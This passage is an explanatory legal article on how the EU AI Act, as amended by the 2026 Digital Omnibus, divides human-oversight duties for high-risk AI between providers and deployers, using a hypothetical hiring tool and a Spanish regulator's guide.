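# Who builds and who carries out human oversight of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

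## What the Act requires and whom it binds

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places few or no duties on most AI systems. Its heaviest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy, cybersecurity, human oversight and other matters. Human oversight means that while a high-risk system is running, a person must be able to follow what it does, disregard its output and, if necessary, stop it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules.

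Two organisations usually share the work of oversight. For example, when an employer buys software for ranking job applications, the company that sells it decides what appears on the recruiter's screen and whether the recruiter can reverse a ranking. The employer decides which recruiter checks the rankings, with what training and in how much time. If either does its part badly, the oversight can fail, and a rejected applicant may not know which of them is at fault. Article 14(3) of the Act divides the work between the two.

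### Which systems are high-risk

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of the area people will use it in or the product it belongs to.

Annex III lists the eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed under each area count. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

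A company can take a listed system out of the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it shows that the system does only a minor job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work, and does not profile people. Software that only converts CVs into a common file format could qualify. Scoring applicants' suitability from their personal data is profiling, so software that does this cannot be exempted.

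Adding a human reviewer to a high-risk AI system does not change its classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a reviewer cannot alter the purpose or area for which the company intends the system. The reviewer's role may help show that the system's own task is only preparatory, but a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A CV-ranking tool is therefore still high-risk even if an employer's recruiter makes every final choice. The guidelines are a draft for consultation, and the Commission notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

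Annex I covers the product route and lists EU product-safety laws, including those on toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law also requires a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check of the product against the safety rules. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The system's purpose is to save energy, but it is still a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form, or a fire or an explosion. A system that only schedules the heating around the household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

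That example should still hold after the 2026 amendments. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a reprint of the amending text by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, contains a new Article 6(1a) that excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, convenience and the like. Article 6(1b) re-includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

Article 14 applies directly to only some Annex I products. Medical devices and gas appliances are in Section A of the annex, where the Act's requirements apply. Cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery are in Section B, where hardly any of the Act applies and each sector's own rules are to introduce the requirements. For Section A products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17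 to 25 of the Act. Those articles include Article 14 but not Article 26, which sets out the duties of the organisation using the system. For some products, the builder's oversight duties could therefore move into another law while the user's duties stay in the AI Act.

### Provider and deployer

The Act calls the builder the provider, meaning the person or body that creates an AI system, or commissions one from someone else, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the recruitment example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The recruiter is the overseer, the natural person to whom the deployer assigns human oversight, and is neither provider nor deployer.

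These roles depend on what an organization does, so they can overlap or shift. An agency that builds a tool for its own staff is both provider and deployer. A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk.

A system's intended purpose is the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. Whether the system is high-risk depends on this description, and the provider must settle the question before the first sale. The provider cannot rule out high-risk status with a disclaimer alone. The European Commission would disregard a line in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

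Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use, which cover the system's purpose, limits, proper use and oversight measures. Many deployers cannot inspect how the system works, so the instructions will be their main source of knowledge about it. Deployers are also legally required to use the system in accordance with the instructions.

### Article 14 in outline

Article 14 has five paragraphs, and the Omnibus changed none of them. The European Commission's page *Article 14* gives the full wording from the consolidated text of July 2026.

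Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that natural persons can "effectively" oversee them while the systems are in use.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers use for the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning a use outside that purpose which the provider could have expected. It applies particularly to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore partly a backstop, which should give a person a chance to catch, for example, an error that better training data cannot remove.

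Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. There are two types of measures, and a system may need one or both. Built-in measures are those the provider identifies and, where technically feasible, builds into the system before it goes on the market or into service. Deployer-implemented measures are those the provider identifies beforehand and that are suitable for the deployer to carry out.

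Paragraph 4 turns to the overseer. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer is able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
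- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

All five points describe abilities, so on the wording alone, a hiring tool with a working override satisfies the fourth even if no recruiter ever uses the override.

Paragraph 5 adds a check for remote biometric identification, the identification of people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

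Article 14(1) requires that a high-risk system "shall be designed and developed" so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting that requirement. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. If a recruiter cannot reverse a ranking tool's result, the problem falls under Article 14 when the tool provides no means of doing so, and under Article 26 when the recruiter lacks the authority. It is harder to tell which article applies in other cases, for instance when the tool allows reversal but the provider's instructions do not explain when to use it.

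### When the duties begin

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The original Act would have applied them to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

The legislators' main reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. A system that conforms to harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in organisations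 that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The others are still in development, so a provider designing an override function today has no harmonised standard on human oversight to follow.

Some systems will escape the duties even after the new dates. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the rules take effect only if its design changes significantly from then on. The cut-off is presumably 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, since Article 111(2) now refers to the application dates in Article 113. (The Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the Omnibus, still give 2 August 2026.)

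According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, this exemption attaches to the "type and model" of a system. If a provider lawfully sells a single unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling the same model afterwards with no new obligations or certification. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could be sold to new employers in 2032 without having to meet Article 14. Those employers would have no duties under Article 26 either, because the exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers.

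How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. The recital is not quite consistent, since it grants the exemption while the design "remains unchanged" and then withdraws it on "any significant change". The article uses only the second formula, and an article prevails over a recital, so minor updates should not end the exemption. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change in substance with a substantial modification, which is a change made after the system is on the market that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Providers update AI software often, so many may lose the exemption sooner than they expect. But the rule also gives them a reason to keep an old design unchanged, even if its oversight tools are poor.

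The exemption is temporary for systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design has changed. A private bank or employer with an old, unaltered system has no such deadline.

Until December 2027, no authority can order a provider to redesign a system under Article 14 or make a deployer comply with Article 26, and there can be no rulings enforcing either article. Article 4, a related duty that already applies, requires providers and deployers of all AI systems to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus made explicit that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

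The most authoritative source on the oversight duties is the text of the Act, with its recitals as an aid to interpretation. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which will cover both building oversight into a system and carrying it out. In May 2026 it still described this guidance as future work. Rulings under other laws, especially the General Data Protection Regulation, show how courts treat a decision that a machine prepares and a person signs. Those laws govern many of the same systems today, but their tests differ from the AI Act's, and a court need not follow rulings under one law when applying another. Experiments show how often people notice a machine's mistakes. That bears directly on whether oversight is "effective" under Article 14(1), though a court would still have to decide how effective the law requires it to be.

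## How Article 14(3) divides oversight measures

Article 14(3) divides oversight measures into two types. In the European Commission's consolidated text, point (a) calls for built-in measures "when technically feasible", and point (b) covers measures "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". Measures must belong to "either one or both" types and be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system.

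No court has ruled on this sentence yet, so any reading of it has to rely on its wording, the neighbouring provisions, the earlier drafts and a non-binding guide by a Spanish authority.

### The wording

"Commensurate" means that the amount of oversight depends on three things, the first of which is risk. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) compares a factory robot that helps a worker with assembly and an AI tool that assesses university applications. The robot might need a stop button or a manual control. For the admissions tool, it might be enough that the overseer can overwrite or disregard an assessment and report the problem to the provider. The robot can injure someone within a second, whereas a poor assessment does no harm until the admissions committee acts on it.

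A system's level of autonomy is how much it does before a person has to act. If a hiring tool only ranks applicants, the recruiter has time to disregard the ranking. If the tool also sends rejection letters, a person must be able to step in before they go out, or at least reverse a rejection afterwards.

Context of use is harder for the provider to assess because the provider has to predict it. A measure that suits a bank with its own team of statisticians may be useless in a shop with six employees. Article 9(5), on risk management, similarly requires the provider to consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer, and the setting in which the deployer will presumably use the system.

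"When technically feasible" applies only to building a measure into the system. A provider that cannot do this may still have to identify a measure that the deployer can carry out. If neither type of measure would make oversight effective, the system fails Article 14(1), which has no feasibility exception, and the provider may not lawfully sell it. The phrase also doesn't cover cost, so a provider that leaves out a confidence indicator because it is expensive would have to argue that the indicator is disproportionate to the risk.

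Both points of Article 14(3) use the words "identified" and "by the provider", so the provider chooses both types of measure, and must do so before the first sale. The two types differ in who carries them out. A deployer can add its own measures, such as a weekly review of rejected applications, but these do not count towards the provider's compliance because the provider did not identify them. Article 26 determines whether the deployer must carry out the measures the provider identified.

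EU product law explains why the Act gives the choice to the provider. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act borrows much of its wording from a 2008 decision on product safety. That decision rests on the idea that the manufacturer is best placed to assess the product because it knows the design and production process in detail. This makes good sense for a lift or a toy, but human oversight depends much more on the workplace, which the provider may never see.

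Under Article 14(3), the provider can pass on only measures that are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". The Act does not define "appropriate", but a measure can hardly qualify if the deployer lacks the information, staff or access to carry it out. For example, if a provider instructs employers to check its hiring tool for bias inherited from the training data, an employer that has never seen the data cannot do so. Employers could follow an instruction to reread every CV by hand, but that would defeat the purpose of buying the tool, and the provider should expect them to ignore it. An instruction to have a recruiter read the CVs of applicants just below the cut-off is more reasonable.

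### Whether one type can be enough

The words "either one" allow a provider to rely on a single type of measure. Relying only on deployer-implemented measures is easiest to imagine when a system's output has no effect by itself. For example, if a tool only produces a list of scores, a recruiter can disregard it without a special button. Even then, Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system for effective oversight, and Article 14(4) requires that the overseer be able to interpret the scores and notice when something has gone wrong. A provider would struggle to meet these requirements through written procedures alone.

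A provider could also identify only built-in measures. The deployer would still have to assign oversight to competent people under Article 26, so the system would have an overseer in any case. Whether that overseer would be effective is another matter. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight:

- The overseer has the power to change the outcome.
- The overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
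- The overseer has enough self-control to decide on an action and follow through with it.
- The overseer's intentions fit the role, which chiefly means wanting to reduce the risk.

A provider can do much for the first two through system design, but the last two depend more on the person and the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Good design may help a little, but shorter shifts would probably help more, and only the deployer can arrange those. They also warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence. Their examples include a stop button that malfunctions, which is more likely the provider's fault, and a workplace where the overseer's actions are ignored by default, which is more likely the deployer's.

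Sterz and colleagues propose the four conditions as one of several possible philosophical accounts, and no authority has to apply them. Still, the conditions suggest that most systems will need both types of measure, even if the Act permits just one.

### Whether built-in measures come first

Suppose a provider of a hiring tool could build in a warning for unreliable rankings, but instead tells employers to train their recruiters to spot them. This is cheaper for the provider because the employers pay for the training. Whether the Act allows this depends on whether built-in measures take priority over measures left to employers.

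Article 9(5) supports the view that they do. It requires the provider to deal with risks in three steps, first eliminating or reducing them through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, the provider must then put in place measures to mitigate and control the risks that it cannot eliminate. Lastly, it must give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. EU machinery law has long used much the same order, because a guard over a blade works even when the operator has not read the manual. Since Article 14(2) makes reducing risk the aim of human oversight, oversight measures are presumably risk management measures too, and the order should apply to them. The warning would then come before the training, and the provider would have to build it if feasible.

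The phrase "when technically feasible" in Article 14(3)(a) supports the same reading. If providers could choose freely between the two types, the phrase would be unnecessary, because they could decline to build in a measure even when it was feasible. The phrase makes most sense if the legislators expected providers to build in what they could.

Recital 73 adds some support. It calls for measures which guarantee, "where appropriate", that the system works within built-in limits it cannot override (*Recital 73*, online copy by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). For example, a drug-delivery system could have a maximum dose that the AI cannot exceed. The recital also calls it essential, "as appropriate", to include mechanisms that help the overseer decide if, when and how to intervene. Only the provider can supply these limits and mechanisms.

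One argument against a priority is that the words "either one or both" rank neither type above the other. Another is that the legislators wrote an order of steps into Article 9(5) and could have repeated it in Article 14(3), but chose a test of proportion instead. On this view, the provider of the hiring tool has to show only that trained recruiters would keep the risk in check, and need not explain why it left out the warning.

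Recital 73 is also weaker support than it first appears. The sentence on in-built constraints also calls for overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. The recital gives neither aim priority, and "where appropriate" applies to both. In any case, a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain.

A more technical objection is that a warning on the screen and a review by a recruiter could both be control measures under the second step of Article 9(5), which would then not rank one above the other. The first step is about removing a hazard, for instance by training the hiring tool on better data so that it makes fewer bad rankings. Article 14(2) indicates that human oversight deals mainly with the risks that remain.

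This objection is good, but it does not cover every deployer-implemented measure. Some are little more than advice in the instructions or a training course, and information and training are the third step of Article 9(5). A provider that could build an effective control but only gives advice has skipped the second step. The better view is probably that Article 14(3) does not generally rank the two types, while Article 9(5) stops a provider from substituting instructions or training for a feasible control that would reduce the risk further. The provider in the example would then have to build the warning, unless it could show that the warning would add little to what trained recruiters notice anyway. A court could still give more weight to the words "either one or both" in Article 14(3).

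### Measures that both organisations share

Some measures do not fit clearly into either type. For example, a city might use an AI system that pays small housing grants automatically and sends larger ones to an official for approval. The provider builds the approval function, and the city sets the amount above which approval is necessary. Officials might see most of the grants if that threshold is €300, but hardly any if it is €3,000.

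Article 14(3) can cover this feature if it is treated as two measures. The approval function is a built-in measure, and setting the threshold is a deployer-implemented one. Because the provider must identify deployer-implemented measures beforehand, it must have worked out how the threshold affects the risk and explained this to the city. If it supplies an empty field with no guidance, it has arguably not identified a measure and has left part of its own task to the city.

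The provider could avoid the problem by fixing the threshold itself, but then a city with unusually large grants could not adapt it. A range with a default value is probably better. If the city picks an amount within the range and the oversight still fails, the provider's assessment is the first thing to question. A city that finds a way to go beyond the range has departed from the instructions for use.

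Conformal prediction, a technique that Sterz and colleagues describe, also relies on a threshold. The system proposes a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set contains the correct answer with at least the probability that someone has fixed in advance. If the set holds only one answer, the system decides alone, and if it holds several, a person chooses among them. A higher probability generally means larger sets, and so more cases for people to decide. This technical setting also determines how many overseers the deployer needs, so the provider should explain it in the instructions even if the deployer cannot change it.

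The provider and deployer also share the two-person check for face recognition, since the provider can build in the two confirmations but only the deployer can supply the two people.

### How the Spanish agency assigns the measures

The most detailed official attempt to assign oversight measures is a guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025). It grew out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies try out the Act's requirements with authorities' help. The guide is not binding, and the December 2025 version predates the Digital Omnibus. It uses two invented examples: a system that proposes amounts of aid for families at risk of social exclusion, and a smart insulin pump for people with a chronic disease.

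The agency summarizes Article 14(3) as requiring the provider to give the deployer measures that make human monitoring easier, and the deployer to implement them. This describes point (b) well but is a poor description of point (a), because the provider carries out built-in measures itself. The guide's detailed assignments are more useful than this summary.

| Measure in the guide | Provider's part | Deployer's part |
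|---|---|---|
| Interface for monitoring the system | Supplies it | Uses it while the system is running |
| Governance model (roles, procedures, risk management and training) | Has its own during development, and supplies guides for the period of use | Adapts the guides to its own organisation and procedures |
| Forced-error mode | Builds it, for test environments only | Uses it to test and train staff before and during use |
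| Level of autonomy | Builds the mechanisms that each level needs | Chooses the level and the procedure that goes with it |

Nearly every measure in the table has a part for the provider and a part for the deployer. With the interface, for example, the provider has to present the same information differently to different people. The doctors who supervise the insulin pump need to see whether the doses are having the right medical effect, the technicians need technical data on the same question, and the patients need the kind of explanation a doctor would give at a check-up. All three groups then have to use what the provider has given them, and under the governance model the deployer draws up procedures for handling alerts and checking doses.

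The forced-error mode is a measure against automation bias. The system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer checks whether its staff catch them. With the pump, the system might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor should notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. With family aid, the system might propose an amount that does not match the family's income and needs. AESIA wants this mode confined to test environments, since a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. But staff may then know they are being tested and pay more attention than usual.

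The assignment of autonomy is the most debatable. AESIA distinguishes a system in which a person intervenes before every action ("human in the loop") from one that acts by itself and lets a person reverse the action later ("human on the loop"). The deployer chooses between them based on how it uses the system. The agency usually recommends the first for high-risk uses, and does so in both of its examples, where a doctor validates or adjusts each dose and an official validates each amount of aid. Article 14 requires that people be able to override outputs, but not that they approve each one. The agency also wants the system to record what it proposed and what the person decided, so that someone could later check how often the officials changed an amount.

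Article 14(3) gives the provider the task of choosing oversight measures, and a deployer with a free choice of autonomy level would be doing that task itself. The provider can keep the task by deciding before the sale which levels are safe and letting the deployer choose among those. If the maker of the insulin pump assessed it on the assumption that a doctor approves every dose, a hospital that switches to checking doses once a week would be outside that assessment, even if the software allowed the change. The maker should then either block the weekly setting or assess it as well.

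The pump in the guide is also an easy example, because the patient waits for the doctor's approval before refilling it and taking the dose. Many real devices adjust insulin every few minutes, too often for a doctor to approve each adjustment. Oversight of these devices would have to rely on built-in limits, alarms and later review.

AESIA's division of work at the design stage suits custom-made software better than off-the-shelf software. AESIA expects the deployer to identify which of the Act's requirements its business process must meet, and to confirm through acceptance tests that the finished system supports them. A ministry that commissions a system can do this, but a small employer that buys a finished hiring tool online has no part in its design. In both cases, the Act makes the provider responsible for these requirements.

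### What the provider must record

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and Annex IV sets out the minimum contents. The documentation must assess the oversight measures that the system needs under Article 14 and the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret its output. It must also describe in detail how people can monitor and control the system, including the oversight measures. Finally, it must contain the instructions for use, a basic description of the user interface and a description of the provider's risk management.

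The word "assessment" bears on priority because a provider that chose training over an on-screen warning will have to document how it concluded that the system needed training. Annex IV does not expressly require the provider to sort its measures into the two types in Article 14(3), but a careful provider would do so. A shared measure, such as the approval threshold, should then appear under both types, with the range of values the provider considers safe.

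Most deployers will never see this reasoning. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the draft Act required providers to show their technical documentation only to bodies involved in regulation or conformity assessment, and this is still broadly true. The deployer receives only the instructions for use, which need not explain why the provider rejected other measures. An employer that suspects its provider of passing on too much work would have to complain to the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks AI systems and operators against the Act and can demand the technical documentation.

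In its guide, AESIA recommends 32 documents on human oversight, assigning 20 to the provider, 11 to the deployer and one to both. The provider's share includes manuals on the monitoring interface, the forced-error mode and the means of stopping the system. The deployer is to record the level of autonomy it uses and the procedure for that level. Annex IV places no such duty on deployers, but these records would help an employer or a hospital show later that it carried out its share of the oversight.

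### How the wording developed

A leaked draft of the Act would have given deployers much more specific oversight duties than the final text does. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius compared this draft, dated January 2021, with the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The draft required providers to specify organisational measures, including measures to ensure that overseers could decide against using the system or its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". It also obliged users, the drafts' term for deployers, to follow these measures.

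The April proposal dropped this. It already divided oversight measures into those the provider builds in and those suitable for the user to implement, but it stressed the "user's discretion" in organising its own resources and activities to implement them. It mentioned the overseer's competence, training and authority only in a recital.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found it somewhat strange that the Act placed no oversight duty directly on the user, who simply had to follow the provider's manual. A provider willing to take regulatory risks could write instructions that did not demand rigorous oversight, and a user that followed them would not be liable. But they saw some value in the user's duties to follow the instructions and monitor the system, since injured people might be able to rely on those duties in national courts.

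The final text, adopted in 2024, addresses part of the criticism. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must choose overseers with suitable skills and authority even if the instructions do not require it. The legislators also added a requirement that measures be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an authority has a ground for objecting to lax instructions. Article 26(3) preserves the user's discretion as the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when implementing the measures the provider has indicated.

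The leaked clause on fear of negative consequences was not restored. Article 14(4) requires that the overseer be able to disregard an output, but no article expressly protects a recruiter whose manager resents the delay. One could reasonably argue that an employer who punishes recruiters for overriding the tool has not given them the "authority" that Article 26(2) requires, though the leaked wording would have made that argument unnecessary.

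### Where the official guidance stands

Article 96(1)(a) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the high-risk rules. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice reposted by the European Office of Cyprus, lists two relevant documents that the Commission planned to develop during 2026, one on the high-risk requirements and the other on the obligations of providers and deployers. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published either, even as a draft.

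The Digital Omnibus sets no firm date for them. In its recitals, the European Union asks the Commission to have support for compliance in place "in due time" before the high-risk rules apply. For AI in products covered by Annex I, however, the Commission should publish guidelines by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules for those products begin. These guidelines are to explain how companies can fit the Act's risk management into the systems they already run under product law. A provider of hiring software, which falls under Annex III, has no comparable date.

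A technical standard may answer some of the questions first. AESIA's guide refers to a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, which was still in development in December 2025. According to the European Parliament, no harmonised standard on oversight had been published by October 2026. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021 that standards would be "where the real rule-making" took place, because companies find it cheaper and safer to follow a standard than to interpret the law. If so, the standard on oversight could do more than the Commission's guidelines to settle which measures providers build in and which they leave to deployers.

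The Commission has made more progress on a related duty of deployers. Article 27 requires certain deployers of Annex III systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system. Their assessment must describe how they will implement the human oversight measures in line with the provider's instructions for use. The Commission has drafted a template for this assessment, and the public can comment on it until 15 January 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a notice of 16 November 2026. An explanatory notice with the draft covers, among other things, how the assessment relates to the provider's obligations.

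## A hiring tool bought by an employer

In the simplest case under Article 14(3), one provider supplies a system to one deployer, who uses it unchanged. Suppose a software company (the provider) sells a tool that ranks job applications, and a retailer (the deployer) buys it to fill trainee posts and keeps the software company's name on it.

The example is invented. There are no rulings yet, so the analysis is based on the text of the Act and on how lawyers and scholars have interpreted it.

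*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools work. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) The software first extracts information from each CV and from the job description. It converts both into lists of numbers, scores each applicant by how closely the two lists match, and puts the highest scorers on a shortlist. In some tools, a language model scores applicants directly. A recruiter decides whom to hire only after these steps. A mistake in extracting the information, such as a misread employment date, can therefore lower an applicant's rank, and the recruiter may see only the low rank.

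### Ten oversight measures

The table sorts ten measures that the provider might choose for this tool. "Mixed" measures have a built-in part and a part that the retailer carries out.

| Measure | Type | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons shown beside each rank | Built-in | Only the provider can draw them from the scoring process |
| Notice that two scores are too close to tell apart | Built-in | It depends on the provider's tests of the tool's accuracy |
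| Override button | Built-in | The retailer cannot add functions to the software |
| Stop button | Built-in | The provider must also decide what happens to half-processed applications |
| Forced review before a rejection goes out | Mixed | The provider builds the block, and the retailer supplies the reviewer |
| Random sample of low-ranked applications | Mixed | The tool draws the sample, and recruiters read it |
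| Log of overrides and suspensions | Mixed | The provider designs the log, and the retailer keeps and checks it |
| Reviewer training | Deployer-implemented | The retailer picks the reviewers and frees them for training, even if the provider writes the course |
| Minimum time per file | Deployer-implemented | The retailer controls the recruiters' workload |
| Authority to depart from the ranking | Deployer-implemented | It comes from the retailer's own rules and managers |

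An oversight measure that the provider builds into the tool can still create work for the retailer. Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether they have considered "frictional AI", meaning designs that deliberately slow the reviewer down. For instance, a provider could hide the score until the recruiter has opened the CV. This would take the provider a little programming, but the retailer's recruiters would spend more time on every application.

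The override button and the authority to depart from the ranking are different measures, and each is of little use without the other. Punzi and colleagues ask whether overseers can change outputs only in exceptional cases that the provider defines, or more freely, for example to correct a misread CV or adjust a ranking. If the button works only in a few listed cases, a recruiter with full authority cannot correct most mistakes. If it always works but the retailer requires a manager's written approval each time, recruiters will probably use it less than they should.

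The provider could try to turn the minimum time per file into a built-in measure by disabling the "reject" button until the file has been open for three minutes. This would ensure that the file is open, but the recruiter could still ignore it. The retailer has more influence than the provider over whether the recruiter pays attention.

The reasons beside each rank also help the retailer answer rejected applicants, who can ask it under Article 86 to explain the tool's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. If the provider has not designed the tool to give reasons, the retailer will have little to tell them.

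### From the instructions to the employer's duties

The provider chooses the measures, and the retailer learns about them from the instructions for use. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to contain the oversight measures under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. This covers both types of measure, so the instructions should describe both the override button and the minimum time per file. Article 13(2) also requires the instructions to be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers.

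Article 13(3)(e) requires the instructions to state what computing and hardware resources the system needs, but no provision expressly requires them to state how many hours of staff time the oversight needs. A retailer may therefore have to guess how many recruiters to assign. It could argue that instructions without an estimate of staff time are not "complete", and a careful provider would include one anyway.

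Article 26(1) requires the retailer to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the tool in accordance with the instructions. For example, it might keep the forced review switched on in every store's account as a technical measure, and draw up a rota of reviewers for the weeks after a job advertisement closes as an organisational one.

Article 26(2) requires the retailer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, regardless of the instructions. For this tool, competence would include knowing what a good trainee application looks like and what the score measures. Authority means the recruiter can shortlist someone the tool ranked 1,400th. The Act does not define "support", but it should include enough time, since a recruiter who has to check 300 files in a morning can't make much use of competence, training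 or authority.

Under Article 26(3), these duties leave the retailer free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the provider's oversight measures. It could have its own staff or an agency review the applications, at head office or in the stores. Article 26(3) also leaves the retailer's other duties under EU and national law in place, so following the instructions is no defence to a claim under, for example, discrimination law.

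Once the tool is running, Article 26(5) requires the retailer to monitor it according to the instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. Suppose the recruiters notice that the tool ranks nearly everyone who wrote a CV in a second language near the bottom, including plainly qualified people. The retailer then has reason to think that the tool may present a risk to fundamental rights even when used as instructed. It must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the tool, even if it has not proved discrimination. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

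Punzi and colleagues turn this duty into practical questions about logging. They ask how the system records a deployer's decision to suspend it, and how much time passed between the first sign of risk and the suspension. The provider has to design a log that captures this information, although the retailer decides whether to suspend the system.

Under Article 26(11), the retailer must also tell applicants that it is using the tool. If it uses the tool on its own employees, for instance to fill trainee posts internally, Article 26(7) requires it to inform them and their representatives beforehand. These duties support oversight indirectly, because an applicant who knows about the tool is more likely to question a strange rejection.

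### Training and the weaker literacy duty

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to the retailer, but the Omnibus weakened it. The original article required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now only have to support the development of that literacy and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to recital 8 of the Omnibus, a strict duty did not suit every provider and deployer and burdened smaller companies in particular.

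This should not lower the standard for overseers, because the sentence about guarantees refers to "this obligation", the one in Article 4. Article 26(2) still requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training. If the retailer offers its reviewers a good online course and none of them finishes it, the retailer may well have complied with Article 4. But from December 2027 it would breach Article 26(2) by assigning those reviewers to the tool. Until then only the weaker Article 4 duty applies, so a retailer using such a tool today has to support its recruiters' learning but does not have to show that they learned anything.

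*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that Article 14 obliges only the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, although the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. The provider can put a warning in the manual and on the screen, but it cannot make the retailer discuss the bias with recruiters or give them examples of bad rankings to practise on. Article 26(2) probably covers such discussion and practice as part of the "necessary" training, but it does not mention the bias.

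### Whether the employer must carry out the measures

So far, the analysis has assumed that the retailer must carry out the measures in the instructions. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to achieve it, while deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice". If they are right, the retailer could ignore the minimum time per file and the sample of low-ranked applications. It would still have to use competent, trained reviewers with authority and support.

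They give three reasons. First, they argue that deployers' general duty to follow the instructions for use "does not clearly extend" to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. Second, the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) requires deployers only to observe the system passively and suspend its use if a risk arises. Third, the only explicit duty on oversight is to assign it to competent people.

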